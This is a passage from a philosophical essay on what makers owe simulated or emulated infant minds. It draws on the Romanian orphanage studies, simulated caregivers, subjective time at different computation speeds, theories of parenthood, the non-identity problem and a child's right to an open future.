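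These cut-offs are tentative. They come from dividing 68 children into small groups, and by the ages of 8 and 12 the early movers no longer had higher IQs than the late movers, although the foster group as a whole was still ahead. The late movers may have caught up, or deprivation may have kept their sensitive periods open for longer. Since every foster child had moved by 33 months, the trial also can't show how a child who moved at age five would fare.

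Staying with the same family became more important as the children grew. By the last assessment, 37 of 65 had left their first foster family. In adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity, and had fewer psychiatric symptoms. The moves were not random, so troubled children may have been more likely to lose their placements, though the two groups had looked similar as infants.

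Later follow-ups are mostly encouraging. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports this effect at age 16. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* found that at an average age of 22.6 the foster group had larger waists and a higher body mass index than the usual-care group, perhaps as a side effect of rapid catch-up growth.

A British study followed 165 children from Romanian institutions who were adopted in the 1990s after 1 to 43 months of deprivation. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* describes that deprivation as "extreme" and "global". *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. Nearly all the lasting problems,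 such as severe cognitive impairment and behaviour resembling autism, were in children adopted later. The Bucharest trial could not have found a threshold at six months, because none of its children reached a foster family that early. Together, the studies are good evidence that months without a family cause harm and that some of it is reversible, but they don't establish a safe number of months.

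### What carries over to software

An emulated human infant would probably need speech, faces and an adult who responds, as the Bucharest children did. A model accurate enough for her to grow up at all will include circuits that depend on them. The findings most likely to carry over are therefore the effects on attachment and IQ, and the value of keeping the same caregiver for years.

The effects on height and waist size would carry over only if the model included hormones and metabolism, since a laboratory could otherwise make her simulated body any size. The timing of sensitive periods might not carry over either. Researchers have begun to identify the molecules that close these periods and ways to remove these "brakes", and a laboratory could perhaps adjust them directly in an emulation. This would help an infant whose first months had gone badly, but it would be a poor reason to allow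 a bad start, since nobody knows what else the brakes do.

Nothing in the Romanian evidence suggests that a program with no attachment circuits, such as Turing's child machine, would be lonely in an empty room. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human being. A child machine might need varied problems, or signals that stay consistent from day to day, and a foster mother might only distract it. Its makers would have to discover its needs by watching how it developed under different conditions, much as Hofer did with his rats, and some of those conditions would be bad for it.

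BabyX is harder to classify because its developers modelled it on a human infant but chose which parts to include. The right kind of voice raises its simulated oxytocin, so it has something like a need for company. If it could feel, its makers couldn't excuse leaving it alone by saying they had invented that need, because they could have chosen not to include it.

### What has to be real

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we don't want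 to be confined to a world that people have made.

An emulated child is in some ways like the person in the tank, but David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that life in a virtual world can be as real and as good as life outside it. On his view, a virtual ball is a real object made of data. It has a position, it can hit other things, and two people can play with it. He also points out that Nozick's machine plays experiences chosen in advance, whereas people in a virtual world make choices and live with the results. Virtual worlds are artificial, but so are cities, and people live well in cities.

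Chalmers's reply works well for most things in a nursery. When an emulated toddler stacks virtual blocks, she really plans, fails and improves, and the skill she gains is her own. Virtual milk is enough too, because her hunger serves to maintain her virtual body's blood sugar, which the milk raises. But if the designers rig the blocks so that her towers never fall, the nursery becomes an experience machine, because she has the experience of building well without learning to build.

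So the simulated objects have to respond consistently to what the child does, but they need not look exactly like real ones. They do need enough detail for her senses to develop. Given what happened to the cats and monkeys, a visual world without fine texture or depth might leave her with poor sight, even if a better world replaced it later.

The need for other people is harder to meet with data. Aur (2014), in *Can we build a conscious machine?*, proposed growing a human brain from stem cells and training it in a virtual world, which he favours partly because it is cheap. He lists the objection that the "child" would grow up in a deprived environment, and answers in one sentence that the virtual world could be combined with a real one. He doesn't say who would be with the child in either world. Children in the Bucharest institutions lived in the real world but lacked a caregiver with time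 for each of them.

### Three kinds of caregiver

A human could raise an emulated infant by putting on a headset and gloves and picking her up in a virtual room. The caregiver's affection would be real even though the furniture was simulated. The Bucharest results are encouraging because foster care was designed to improve relationships and also raised IQ. They don't prove that a plain room is good enough, since foster homes also had more to see and do than institutions.

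The equipment is the main weakness. A headset conveys faces and voices well, but current gloves convey little of how it feels to hold a baby, and none of the warmth that mattered to Hofer's pups. Babies and parents also match each other's expressions and rhythms closely, so even a short delay in the connection could disrupt their play. The same person has to keep coming back, too. If a laboratory staffed the room with whoever was free that week, the baby would have changing caregivers, as in an institution.

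A scripted caregiver would avoid the staffing problem because no person would operate it. It would be a character in the simulation that smiles, sings and rocks the infant according to rules, much as Soul Machines' customer-service avatars smile at customers. It might work better than expected. Newly hatched ducklings will follow almost anything that moves at the right time, and in Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and ran to it when they were frightened. But monkeys who grew up with only a dummy later behaved abnormally with other monkeys. Since the dummy couldn't respond to them as a good script could, the experiments are evidence against unresponsive substitutes but leave open how well a responsive one would work.

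Suppose a script did as well as a foster mother on every measure in the table. Most parents would still be horrified to learn that their own child had spent her first years loving a set of rules, and Nozick's point about doing and seeming explains why. The child wants her mother to be fond of her, and a script can only make it seem so. Some people would conclude that nothing was missing, because it is hard to name a harm that a healthy, happy child would notice. Chalmers's defence doesn't support them here, because although a virtual ball can do what a ball does in the child's world, a smile isn't affection in any world unless somebody means it.

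This objection is strongest when the script is the child's only caregiver. Children have long had dolls and imaginary friends, and a toddler loses little if a scripted character sings to her while her human mother makes supper.

The remaining option is a caregiver who is herself a simulated mind, such as an emulation of a volunteer who has raised children. She could hold the infant without gloves, because both would have virtual bodies, and she could be there at night. If she can feel, her affection is as real as a human foster mother's. But she is then a moral patient too, and the laboratory has created her to meet the infant's needs. Bostrom and Shulman argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, and that even consent may not protect an AI that someone designed to agree. A laboratory with a thousand infants might copy her a thousand times. Each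 copy would soon love a different child, so switching one off after the project would end a life and take away a child's mother.

It may be difficult to tell a scripted caregiver from a simulated mind. To make a character respond more sensitively, engineers have to give it a memory of the child, some model of what she wants and perhaps something that works like concern, which makes it more likely to be a moral patient. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a contented digital actor to play someone in pain, as human actors do, but not if its performance creates a detailed inner character who really suffers. A caregiver program that plays a worried mother could raise the same problem, and a laboratory that picks the most lifelike character available can't avoid it by calling the character a script.

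### A child who thinks her world is the only one

An emulated infant has no beliefs about whether her room is inside a computer, so nobody deceives her by not mentioning it, just as parents do not deceive a baby by not mentioning other planets. The question of deception arises once she is old enough to ask where she came from and who made the sky.

Chalmers argues that people in a simulation would be right about most things, which makes a child's ignorance that she lives in one less serious than it sounds. She can be right that there is a ball under her bed. She would be wrong about what the ball is made of, but so were most people in history. A child whose mother is a scripted character is wrong about something more important, because she falsely believes that her mother loves her.

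She would also be wrong about her own situation. Somebody outside the simulation can change the weather, replace her friends or turn everything off. She can't object to this power, ask to meet the people who have it or seek help from anyone else outside, because she doesn't know it exists. Being honest with her is therefore a way to protect her, as well as part of her education, as it would be for any child.

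Hiding the truth about her world from a child might spare her fear and protect a happy childhood at some ages, but learning it wouldn't have to make her unhappy with that world. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case by asking students to imagine that a machine had produced their lives so far and that they could now leave. When he told them nothing about what their real lives would be like, they split roughly evenly between staying and leaving. People seem to care about the life they already have as well as about contact with reality. A child who had friends and projects in a virtual town might hear about the outside world and choose to stay.

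The makers could therefore reasonably wait until she can understand the answer, but not hide it from her permanently. They are also poor judges of when she is ready, because a child who knows nothing about them is much easier for them to manage.

### How a body shapes what a child can want

The simulated surroundings include the child's own body. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown accepts that a being has moral status because it has a mind, but argues that we can't work out what we owe it without considering its body, because a body determines what the being can do and so influences what it values and prefers.

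McKeown gives the example of a prisoner in shackles. The prisoner's mind may work perfectly, but his captors wrong him by preventing him from acting on what he wants. McKeown also cites work on how bodies guide learning. A human hand closes more easily than it bends backwards, and an arm naturally brings things to the front of the body, so a baby who grasps a toy usually ends up looking at it. She learns at the same time how things feel and how they look, without anyone teaching her.

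This suggests that an emulated infant should have a body much like the one her brain would have developed with. Parts of her brain exist to control arms, so if her makers left the arms out to save computing power, she might be like McKeown's prisoner, trying to reach for things with nothing to reach with. A child machine that never had circuits for arms would not have this problem, and people who pitied it would be imagining themselves in its place.

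A human-like body would also help her caregivers. McKeown argues that the less a being's body resembles ours, the harder it is to understand what it wants. His example is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who has hundreds of love affairs at once and can't explain to her human boyfriend why this takes nothing away from him. A baby can't explain anything, so her caregivers need a face and hands they can read.

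McKeown admits that his approach presumes some similarity between us and the beings in question, and that we couldn't know whether a newly conscious AI felt shackled to its desk unless it told us. Infants raise a further difficulty. The guards frustrate wishes his prisoner already has, but an infant's wishes are still forming, and her makers decide what they can be when they design her body and her room. A child who has never had legs may not ask to run. Her contentment would then show only that her makers had given her few things to want, so it wouldn't prove that they had given her enough.

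### Subjective time

Subjective time is time as it passes for the simulated mind. Bostrom and Shulman propose that it is proportional to the speed of computation. If a computer runs the same simulated day in half the time, the mind still experiences a whole day. This gives a simple formula:

subjective time = clock time × speed

At 100 times normal speed, a child's first 18 years pass in about 66 days. If a human caregiver works for eight hours and then goes home for 16, her absence lasts 1,600 hours for the child, or about 67 days.

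| Speed | An 18-year childhood takes | A 16-hour absence lasts | A one-second wait for an answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/600 | 10,800 years | 1 minute 36 seconds | Less than 2 milliseconds |
| 1 | 18 years | 16 hours | 1 second |
| 10 | 1.8 years | About a week | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 66 days | 67 days | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1,000 | 6.6 days | 1.8 years | 17 minutes |

If laboratory staff kept ordinary hours, leaving at five on Friday and returning at nine on Monday, an infant running at 100 times normal speed would spend almost nine months alone, though nobody had been cruel. Nine months is about as long as babies take to form their first attachments, and longer than the six months that separated the largely unaffected British adoptees from the others.

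A child running at 100 times the speed of everyone who looks after her has, in effect, no company, even when a caregiver is present. A sentence that took the caregiver three seconds to say would last five minutes for the child, and a smile would form too slowly to work as a response to anything the child did. A laboratory therefore couldn't solve the problem by hiring night staff.

Slow simulations have the opposite problem. The simulated cerebellum mentioned earlier ran 600 times slower than real time. For a child simulated at that speed, a one-minute cuddle would last a tenth of a second, and her first two months would take about 100 years, so her caregiver would die before they ended.

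If a child needs company, her makers have a duty to give her companions who live at her speed. Other children at that speed would help but would probably not be enough. Nelson and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys raised with peers but without their mothers became anxious and impulsive adults. A simulated caregiver could keep up with the child, and as long as their whole world ran at one speed, neither would notice how fast it was. Speed does no harm in itself, so a childhood that takes 66 days by the clock could be as long and full for the child as any other, provided that everyone she depends on lives through it at the same speed.

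If the caregivers are human, the obvious answer is to run the child at their pace. The laboratory could also pause her whenever they went home, so that she never experienced her mother's absence. Suppose she is awake for 14 hours of each simulated day, and the computer runs quickly through her sleep but returns to normal speed the moment she stirs. One caregiver working eight hours a day, every day, would then need about 31 years to raise her to 18. Several caregivers working in shifts around the clock could do it in ten and a half, though she would have to divide her attachment among them. A long pause would still separate her from friends outside, who would have kept growing.

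Either way, the upbringing takes years. McCluskey's patient employer, who buys young minds for their long careers, would have good reason to prefer 66 days. But he could get a trained adult that quickly only if she had a family that lived at the same speed. With present or foreseeable technology, its members would have to be simulated minds, with claims of their own.

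## Why a creator might owe an upbringing and not only restraint

A laboratory could keep an emulated infant in a warm virtual room, spare her all hunger and pain, and leave her there alone. A stranger who had never heard of her would also do her no harm, and nobody would blame him for failing to teach her to talk. If we blame the laboratory, we must think it owes her something that strangers don't.

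Everyone has a duty not to torment a being that can feel. We may also owe strangers help in an emergency, so a passer-by should pull a drowning toddler out of a pond, but he doesn't have to bring her up afterwards. Food and being left in peace meet most of an adult mouse's needs, but an infant needs someone to care for her every day for years. A duty to provide that care for a particular child is normally a special obligation.

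Chopra (2015), in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, mentions the straightforward view that we would owe artificial beings like ourselves exactly what we owe any conscious, intelligent being. He adds that our relationship to them makes it harder to determine what we owe them.

### What makers owe that strangers do not

Schwitzgebel argued in a 2015 piece in Aeon magazine that we would owe humanlike robots more than we owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and how their lives went. If a robot suffered needlessly or never developed its potential, much of the fault would lie in our "creation, design or nurturance" of it. Nurturance matters most here, because an infant can miss most of what she might have become without ever being in pain.

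Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the maker to an employer, a parent and a god. They find an employer's duties too weak in most cases, though possibly enough for an artificial being that can already support itself and takes the job willingly. The comparison with a parent works best when the being couldn't survive without its maker's support and the maker shapes its character as it grows. The one flaw they see is that some artificial minds might have mature judgement from the start. A developing mind doesn't, so the comparison suits it better than it suits the minds they mainly considered.

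Someone who runs a simulated world is like a god to the people in it. He can adjust their minds, send them disasters, bring back their dead and return everything to an earlier save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that he probably has a duty to make sure they don't suffer needlessly. We expect more than this of parents, since he could fulfil that duty to an infant by leaving her alone in her room, as long as she was content.

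The comparisons to a parent and to a god also depend on different facts. The parent's duty comes at least partly from having brought the child into existence, and the god's comes from control. A laboratory that creates an infant usually controls the infant too, but if it sells its computers with the infant still on them, the buyer gains control over someone he didn't create.

In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) extend the argument to artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems out of software, robots or chemicals. They think designers, creators, owners and caretakers could all have special obligations, and they add a comparison with pets. Friends, lovers and employees mostly choose to depend on each other, whereas a child, a dog or a simulated person has no say in becoming vulnerable. Someone who takes in a puppy didn't create it, but he owes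 it care because he voluntarily set up a situation in which it depends on him and is attached to him.

The pet comparison is useful for simulated animals but incomplete for an infant. A good owner keeps his dog fed, healthy and in company for life, but never has to prepare it to live without him. Schwitzgebel and Garza say a maker must either support an artificial being or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. An infant needs support first and then preparation for living independently.

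Causing someone to exist doesn't always create a duty to raise them. A doctor who revives a drowned toddler is the reason she is alive, but he doesn't owe her an upbringing, because he found her already in need and left her better off. The laboratory, however, created both the infant and her need for care, and it knew beforehand what infants need.

### The debt of existence

A creator might answer that the created mind is the one that owes something. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine that you have built a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and that it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that its life is worth as much as yours. You reply that it is ungrateful, because it would have had no life without you, and that you never meant to pay forever.

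People sometimes defend eating humanely raised beef in the same way. The steer has several happy years, and the rancher would not have bred it except to kill it, so it could not have had the good life without the early death. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this argument works for cattle, but they reject it for a being with a mind like ours, and they explain why with the story of Ana and Vijay.

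Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a son happily until his ninth birthday, when they decide they would rather buy a boat than go on paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They argue that he had a good life and that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was 18. Almost everyone will find this monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that although the boy in a sense owes his parents his existence, it is "not a callable debt", meaning that his parents can't demand repayment whenever they like. It also differs from an ordinary debt because the boy couldn't have agreed to it before he existed.

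A duty of restraint would already forbid the killing in the story. But suppose that Ana and Vijay let their son live, arrange for someone to deliver groceries, and move onto the boat without him. They can still truthfully say that they would not have had him if they had known what he would cost, but that is no better an excuse for abandoning him than for killing him.

Schwitzgebel and Garza restrict their claim to minds with the full human range of intelligence and expectations of a future life, which no newborn has. Someone who follows Tooley could accept what they say about the boy and still allow a company to delete an infant painlessly, but would have more trouble defending neglect. If a neglected infant is kept running, she becomes a girl of nine with as much moral standing as the boy, and she will still have the poor speech and distrust of adults that the neglect caused.

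### Five candidates for one duty

This leaves open who the maker is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) describes several accounts of how someone becomes a parent in the moral sense, and they conflict sharply over a case like the following.

A laboratory writes a program that grows a simulated embryo from the genome of a woman who once gave blood for research. An engineer types the command that starts the run. The laboratory rents the computers from a cloud company that doesn't look at what its clients compute. When the infant is two months old, a customer pays the laboratory and signs an agreement to bring her up.

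On a genetic account of parenthood, the woman who gave blood is the mother. The philosopher Barbara Hall defended such an account by arguing that people own their genetic material and therefore have a claim to the child who comes from it. Critics reply that this treats children as property, and that if people own themselves, the child owns herself too. Hall's argument is also about rights to a child, but the infant needs somebody with duties to her.

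The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bruce, who stores sperm before a risky medical treatment. The sperm bank mixes up its samples, and a woman called Bessie uses his to conceive a child. Many people doubt that Bruce has become a father in any way that matters morally, and the blood donor is in much the same position. The donor would be closer to an ordinary sperm donor if the laboratory had told her why it wanted the sample.

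Causal accounts hold that people acquire parental duties by causing a child to exist. This explains why a man who fathers a child by accident still has duties to the child. But philosophers have had trouble saying what kind of cause counts. The simplest test asks whether the child would have existed without a person's contribution. The blood donor passes this test, because a different genome would have produced a different child, but the engineer oddly fails it, because a colleague would have typed the same command. The investor who first funded the laboratory may well pass too, and so may the friend who introduced the investor to the laboratory. Philosophers call this the "too many parents" problem.

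A causal theorist could look instead for the person or group that decided the child should exist. This fits the laboratory well, but it brings the theory close to accounts based on intention. Baron (2020) argues in *A lost cause* that causal accounts face a more basic problem. She sets out three criteria that any plausible causal account must meet, and claims that trying to meet all three leads to one or both of two dilemmas that may have no solution. A laboratory is still an easier case than most human families because the same organisation planned the child, designed her and controls her surroundings, so if causing a child to exist ever creates a duty, it should do so here.

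On intentional accounts, a child's parents are the people who set out to create and raise her. The standard example is a couple, the Khans, who choose an egg provider and a sperm provider, find a woman to carry the pregnancy, and take the baby home. They count as her parents, despite contributing no cells, because they planned everything and meant the child to be theirs. The laboratory also planned everything, but if it only wanted a research subject, it never meant to raise the child it made, so on this account she has no parent. The account is mistaken to let a maker avoid a parent's duties by not caring what happens to the child.

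Voluntarist accounts say that parental duties fall on people who accept them. The duties are heavy, and much of their content varies between societies, so it can seem unfair to impose them on anyone who hasn't agreed. The thesis *Voluntarism and Adoption* defends this view with adoption as its main example. By this standard, the customer who signed the agreement has clearly accepted parental duties, but the accidental father has not, and the laboratory may not have.

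Voluntarists can reply that social conventions settle which acts count as accepting the role. A society could decide that anyone who orders an infant mind to be run has thereby agreed to ensure that she is raised. This would be a good convention, but it is hard to believe that an infant whom a laboratory starts running before the convention exists has no claim on the laboratory.

| Account | Laboratory | Engineer | Genome donor | Hardware owner | Customer |
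|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Causal: would she exist without them? | Yes | Not if a colleague would have started the run | Yes | Not if other computers were available | No |
| Causal: did they decide that she should exist? | Yes | Only if acting alone | Only if she agreed to this use | Only if it knew and took part in the decision | Only if she ordered the infant beforehand |
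| Intentional | Only if it meant to raise her | No | No | No | Only if she ordered the infant beforehand |
| Voluntarist | Only if it took on the role | No | No | No | Yes |

On labour-based accounts, the role belongs to whoever has done the work of a parent. Here that is the woman in the headset, who isn't in the table and whom the laboratory hired to hold the infant for her first two months. On strong child-centred accounts, the role goes to whichever willing and competent adult would be best for the child. In the first weeks that might be anyone. Once the infant is attached to her caregiver, it will often be the caregiver, and the customer's contract then begins to look like a threat to the child.

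Much of this disagreement matters less if a parent's duties can be divided among several parties. David Archard distinguishes the obligation to ensure that a child is provided for from the responsibility of raising her from day to day. An abusive father who has left the family can still owe support, though he has lost any right to make decisions about his daughter. In our case, the laboratory has the obligation because it decided to create the child. The responsibility belongs to whoever takes it on, and the laboratory has to find someone if nobody has. The engineer has the ordinary duties of an employee who sees what her employer is doing. If she started the run secretly on her own account, the laboratory's duties fall to her instead.

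Someone could object that merely causing an infant to exist doesn't oblige a creator to give her an upbringing. Elizabeth Brake argues that people who bring a needy child into existence may owe her compensation for her neediness, which is less than we expect of a parent. For a simulated infant, the difference is small. The Bucharest children had food and shelter and still fell far behind, so even a laboratory that owes an infant only a decent route to adulthood owes her an adult who stays with her. The laboratory can be obliged to find someone who loves her, though not to love her itself.

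An infant model built from a scan is a more complicated case because the original child had parents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that parents owe less to an exact duplicate of their child is plausible if someone else makes the duplicate without telling them, but much less so if they consented to the scan. A scanned five-year-old will ask for her mother regardless of what her parents owe her.

### Can a poor upbringing wrong someone who would not otherwise exist?

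In the simplest sense, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been otherwise:

her welfare if it is done < her welfare if it is not done

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, arises when the person an act seems to harm would not otherwise have existed, so there is no alternative in which that person is better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Marie, who is taking a drug that will give any child she conceives now a withered arm. If she conceives now, she will have Amy, but if she waits three months, she will have a different child, Sophie, without the defect. Most people think she should wait. But Amy's life is well worth living, and Amy could not have been born later with two good arms. If Marie goes ahead, it is hard to name anyone she has harmed.

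A laboratory could likewise argue that it had money for nothing better than a scripted caregiver, that the alternative was not to run the infant at all, and that her life is still worth living.

This defence covers much less than it seems to, because most of an upbringing happens after the child exists. Once she is running, either a good or a bad caregiver would be raising the same girl, so giving her the bad one makes her worse off than she would have been. Even if the laboratory had no money for better care when it started the run, each later decision not to look for that money is a decision about an existing child.

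A simulated embryo also differs from Amy in that its development can be postponed. If Marie delays, a different egg and sperm will meet, but a laboratory can save its embryo file, spend three years raising money and hiring people, and then run the same file. If the later run would produce the same infant as an earlier one, running the file too soon harms her. Whether it would is uncertain, as the puzzle about stored embryos showed. Marie's problem returns if every run creates a new being, or if the laboratory uses the delay to change the genome.

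The remaining case is a maker who has no better option, now or later. Joel Feinberg compared creating a child with a hard life to breaking a man's leg while saving him from death, where the greater good justifies the injury. Seana Shiffrin objects that the rescuer prevents a greater harm, whereas a parent only confers a benefit, and we are much more reluctant to injure people without their consent to benefit them. If a rich stranger broke your arm by dropping gold on you, you could complain even if the gold left you better off overall. But every life includes some harm, so Shiffrin's argument may imply that all procreation is wrong.

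A better answer is that one person can wrong another without making her worse off overall. The boy whom Ana and Vijay left alone with the groceries may be glad to be alive, but he still has a complaint against them because they didn't give him something they owed him. A maker who creates an infant knowing that nobody will raise her is like someone who makes a promise he knows he can't keep. Nobody had a claim against him before he made the promise, but that doesn't excuse him for breaking it.

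This answer concerns care and doesn't address which children are good enough to exist. That is an advantage because Adrienne Asch and other writers on disability object to arguments that seem to imply disabled people should never have been born. On this view, Amy has no complaint about her arm as long as Marie raises her well. If we still think Marie should have waited, we need another reason, such as Parfit's suggestion that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

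David Wasserman thinks parents' reasons for having a child should concern the good of that child. Few of the motives for simulating infants would meet that standard. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such children could make our lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after our deaths. Human parents often have children for similar reasons, and we forgive them if they go on to care about the child for her own sake. Researchers could come to care in the same way, but their original motive may keep conflicting with the child's interests, because the upbringing that is best for her will rarely be the most useful for research.

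### Handing the duty over

Adoption suggests that parental duties can be transferred from one person to another. In the debate over sperm and egg donation, some philosophers say that donors take these duties too lightly. Others answer that a donor can transfer them responsibly if the clinic screens the recipients. Rivka Weinberg argues that the duties can't be transferred, because they involve maintaining a particular relationship, which nobody can transfer.

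Weinberg's point has little force against a laboratory that gives up an infant on her first day, since the laboratory has no relationship with her yet. The point becomes stronger with every month the same caregiver spends with her. A laboratory that intends to place an infant with a customer should therefore place her early or let the caregiver go with her.

The laboratory also can't end its duty by selling the child. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that anyone who buys an artificial being, or adopts it from an earlier caretaker, takes on burdens like the maker's. But a seller can accept anyone who pays, whereas many jurisdictions check people's finances, health and history before letting them adopt a child. If the buyer turns out to be cruel or loses interest, the laboratory that chose the buyer has to find the child another home. First placements often end early, as they did in Bucharest.

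Someone can also gain control of a developing mind without agreeing to raise it. When Soul Machines went into receivership, the receivers took control of its assets without agreeing to become parents. If those assets had included a sentient infant, the receivers would still have had duties to her on Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's view, which includes owners and caretakers. They would have had to keep her safe until they found someone else to raise her, and to refuse the highest bidder if he wanted her for another purpose.

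A company can be obliged to provide for a child in much the same way as it can be obliged to pay a pension. It can pay for the computers and the caregivers, and remain liable if they fail her. It can't raise her day to day, because it can't hold her or be someone she becomes attached to. It has to act through people, who may resign, retire or be laid off. Brake has argued that the law should recognise paid childcare workers as family. The case for this is unusually strong when the worker is the only mother a child has had, because without that recognition the company could end the child's closest relationship by cutting a job.

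### Makers who cannot raise what they make

The simplest way to avoid the duty is not to create the child. Joanna Bryson thinks we should make no robots with moral status. Her reasons mostly concern people, who would lose useful tools and might escape blame for what their machines did, but she also asks why we should design beings that compete with us and fear injury or humiliation. Danaher replies that the same argument would count against having children. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, because even simple robots might behave enough like animals to count. This second reply is weaker for developing minds, because somebody might build a robot with some moral status unintentionally, but nobody grows a simulated human brain without meaning to.

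Danaher applies Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence to those who go ahead with making robots. Under this principle, nobody has to have a child, but anyone who does should choose, from the children she could have, the one likely to have the best life. Critics say it puts too heavy a burden on women, who would have to go through IVF and embryo testing, and that genes predict little about how well a life will go. Danaher thinks both objections are much weaker for robots, because manufacturers choose freely to make them, their own bodies aren't involved, and they can control a robot's design far more precisely than parents can control a genome. Jackson and Williams (2021) note in *Social Good Versus Robot Well-Being* that the duties would then begin at the design stage, since robots with moral status would exist only through deliberate design.

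Danaher is right about the burden. He is less convincing about control when the mind has to grow. Its makers choose a starting point, but much of what follows depends on the people who raise it and on rules of growth the makers only partly understand. A laboratory could pick the most promising of a thousand embryos and then ruin the child's upbringing. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask less of makers at the design stage, requiring only that they avoid features that would doom a being to pointless misery. That seems enough if a real upbringing follows.

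Several philosophers think people should have children only if there is a prospect of raising them. Laura Purdy thinks people shouldn't have children unless they can give them a decent life, with clean water, good food, shelter, education and medical care. The usual objection is that most of the world's children would then have been wrongly created. This objection is serious because poor people have as much interest in a family as anyone else, and stopping them would mean interfering with their bodies. But a laboratory can't rely on it, because it has no such interest and can keep the mind's file unrun until it has the means. Onora O'Neill understands the right to procreate as including an intention to raise the child to a life at least normal for her society, so a laboratory without that intention couldn't appeal to that right either.

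Danaher reaches a similar conclusion about robots, suggesting that perhaps nobody should make them if the resources to care for them are missing. For an infant mind, those resources include people and time as well as computers. A three-year grant doesn't cover an 18-year childhood, even if caregivers work around the clock to shorten it. A laboratory with such a grant should not run the file until somebody who can finish raising the child has agreed to do so.

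## What care and education would require

A laboratory that has found someone to raise an emulated child still has to decide what her upbringing should achieve. She should live well as a child and become able to run her own life. An afternoon of play serves both aims, but a seven-year-old who hates learning to read may have to be unhappy now to benefit later. Unlike a parent, her makers could edit out the hatred, or restore her to her state that morning and try a different book.

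### Keeping a future open

In 1980 Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. He thought some of a child's rights come from her dependence on adults and cover food, clothing, shelter, care and protection. Others are rights to adult freedoms she can't use yet, such as choosing a religion or a job. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes adults as trustees who look after these freedoms until she can use them. Someone can violate these rights before then. For example, cutting off a two-month-old's legs would violate her right to walk down the street when she is older.

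A simulated child could lose such a freedom without anyone attacking her. If her makers save money by leaving out whatever lets a brain learn language, they close off most of the lives she might have chosen. Writers on human reproduction already appeal to a child's open future when they argue against cloning and genetic selection, but they disagree about how such choices would threaten it, as Mianna Lotz notes in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child’s right to an open future*.

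Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that Feinberg never established a right that could guide parents. The wrong of cutting off a baby's legs doesn't show that parents must keep particular options open, because it is an assault even if she would never have walked, and because it destroys a capacity. Nor can we infer the right from the respect we owe to adults' choices, because that respect concerns what someone decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it makes no difference that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child doesn't yet make the kind of decision this respect protects.

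If children had a right to as many options as possible, some harmless parents would also count as wronging them. Millum imagines Graeme, who declines to have his daughter baptised into a sect that admits only people baptised as infants, and Shamina, who takes a job in a city where her son's new school has no music lessons. Each parent closes off an option without seeming to wrong the child. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but applying it requires some other way to decide which options matter.

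The demand for as many options as possible is even less plausible for simulated children. Their makers could give them wings or a sense of magnetic north, and every ability left out would close an option. But Millum also mentions a much weaker right, which protects only the development of the capacities a person needs to make her own choices. He sets it aside because hardly any philosopher disputes it for human children. It would matter for simulated children, because their makers choose their capacities and might profit from omitting some. For example, it would forbid a company to design a child who would grow into a cheerful clerk, unable to question whether she wants the job.

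### Working her way out of childhood

Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, starts from the fact that treating someone like a child is normally wrong, because it means treating her life as not quite hers to lead. Something about children must therefore justify treating them this way. On Schapiro's account, a child has no settled values by which to judge her own impulses. A four-year-old who wants a biscuit and also wants to please her father acts on whichever wish is stronger. She can't acquire settled values just by deciding to, which is why Schapiro considers childhood a predicament.

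Children grow out of childhood partly through play, in which they try on being a doctor or a pirate and find out what it is like to speak for themselves. PLATO's *What is a child*, a sketch of the argument on a site about philosophy for young people, explains that adults have a duty to help children "work their way out of childhood". A simulated child would therefore need time to play at roles that are of no use to her makers. If they trained her only on tasks with right answers, she would get better at the tasks without finding out what she cared about.

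Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, places Schapiro's view in a tradition going back to Aristotle, which treats children as unfinished adults. This tradition is risky for digital children if their makers conclude that childhood is only preparation for adulthood. A laboratory might have only enough money to run a digital child until she is six. It shouldn't start her, but if it does, she should still have games and a friend, even though she won't reach adulthood.

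### Teaching values and writing them in

Parents are supposed to influence what their children want. Millum thinks that parents would be failing a child if they left her to form her own moral character. But the method can make influence wrong. It is acceptable to put a man off whisky by explaining the link between alcohol and cancer, but not by hypnotising him without his consent. By the same standard, showing an emulated toddler that the cat runs away when she pulls its tail is teaching, while adjusting her neural connections overnight so that she no longer wants to pull it is much closer to hypnosis.

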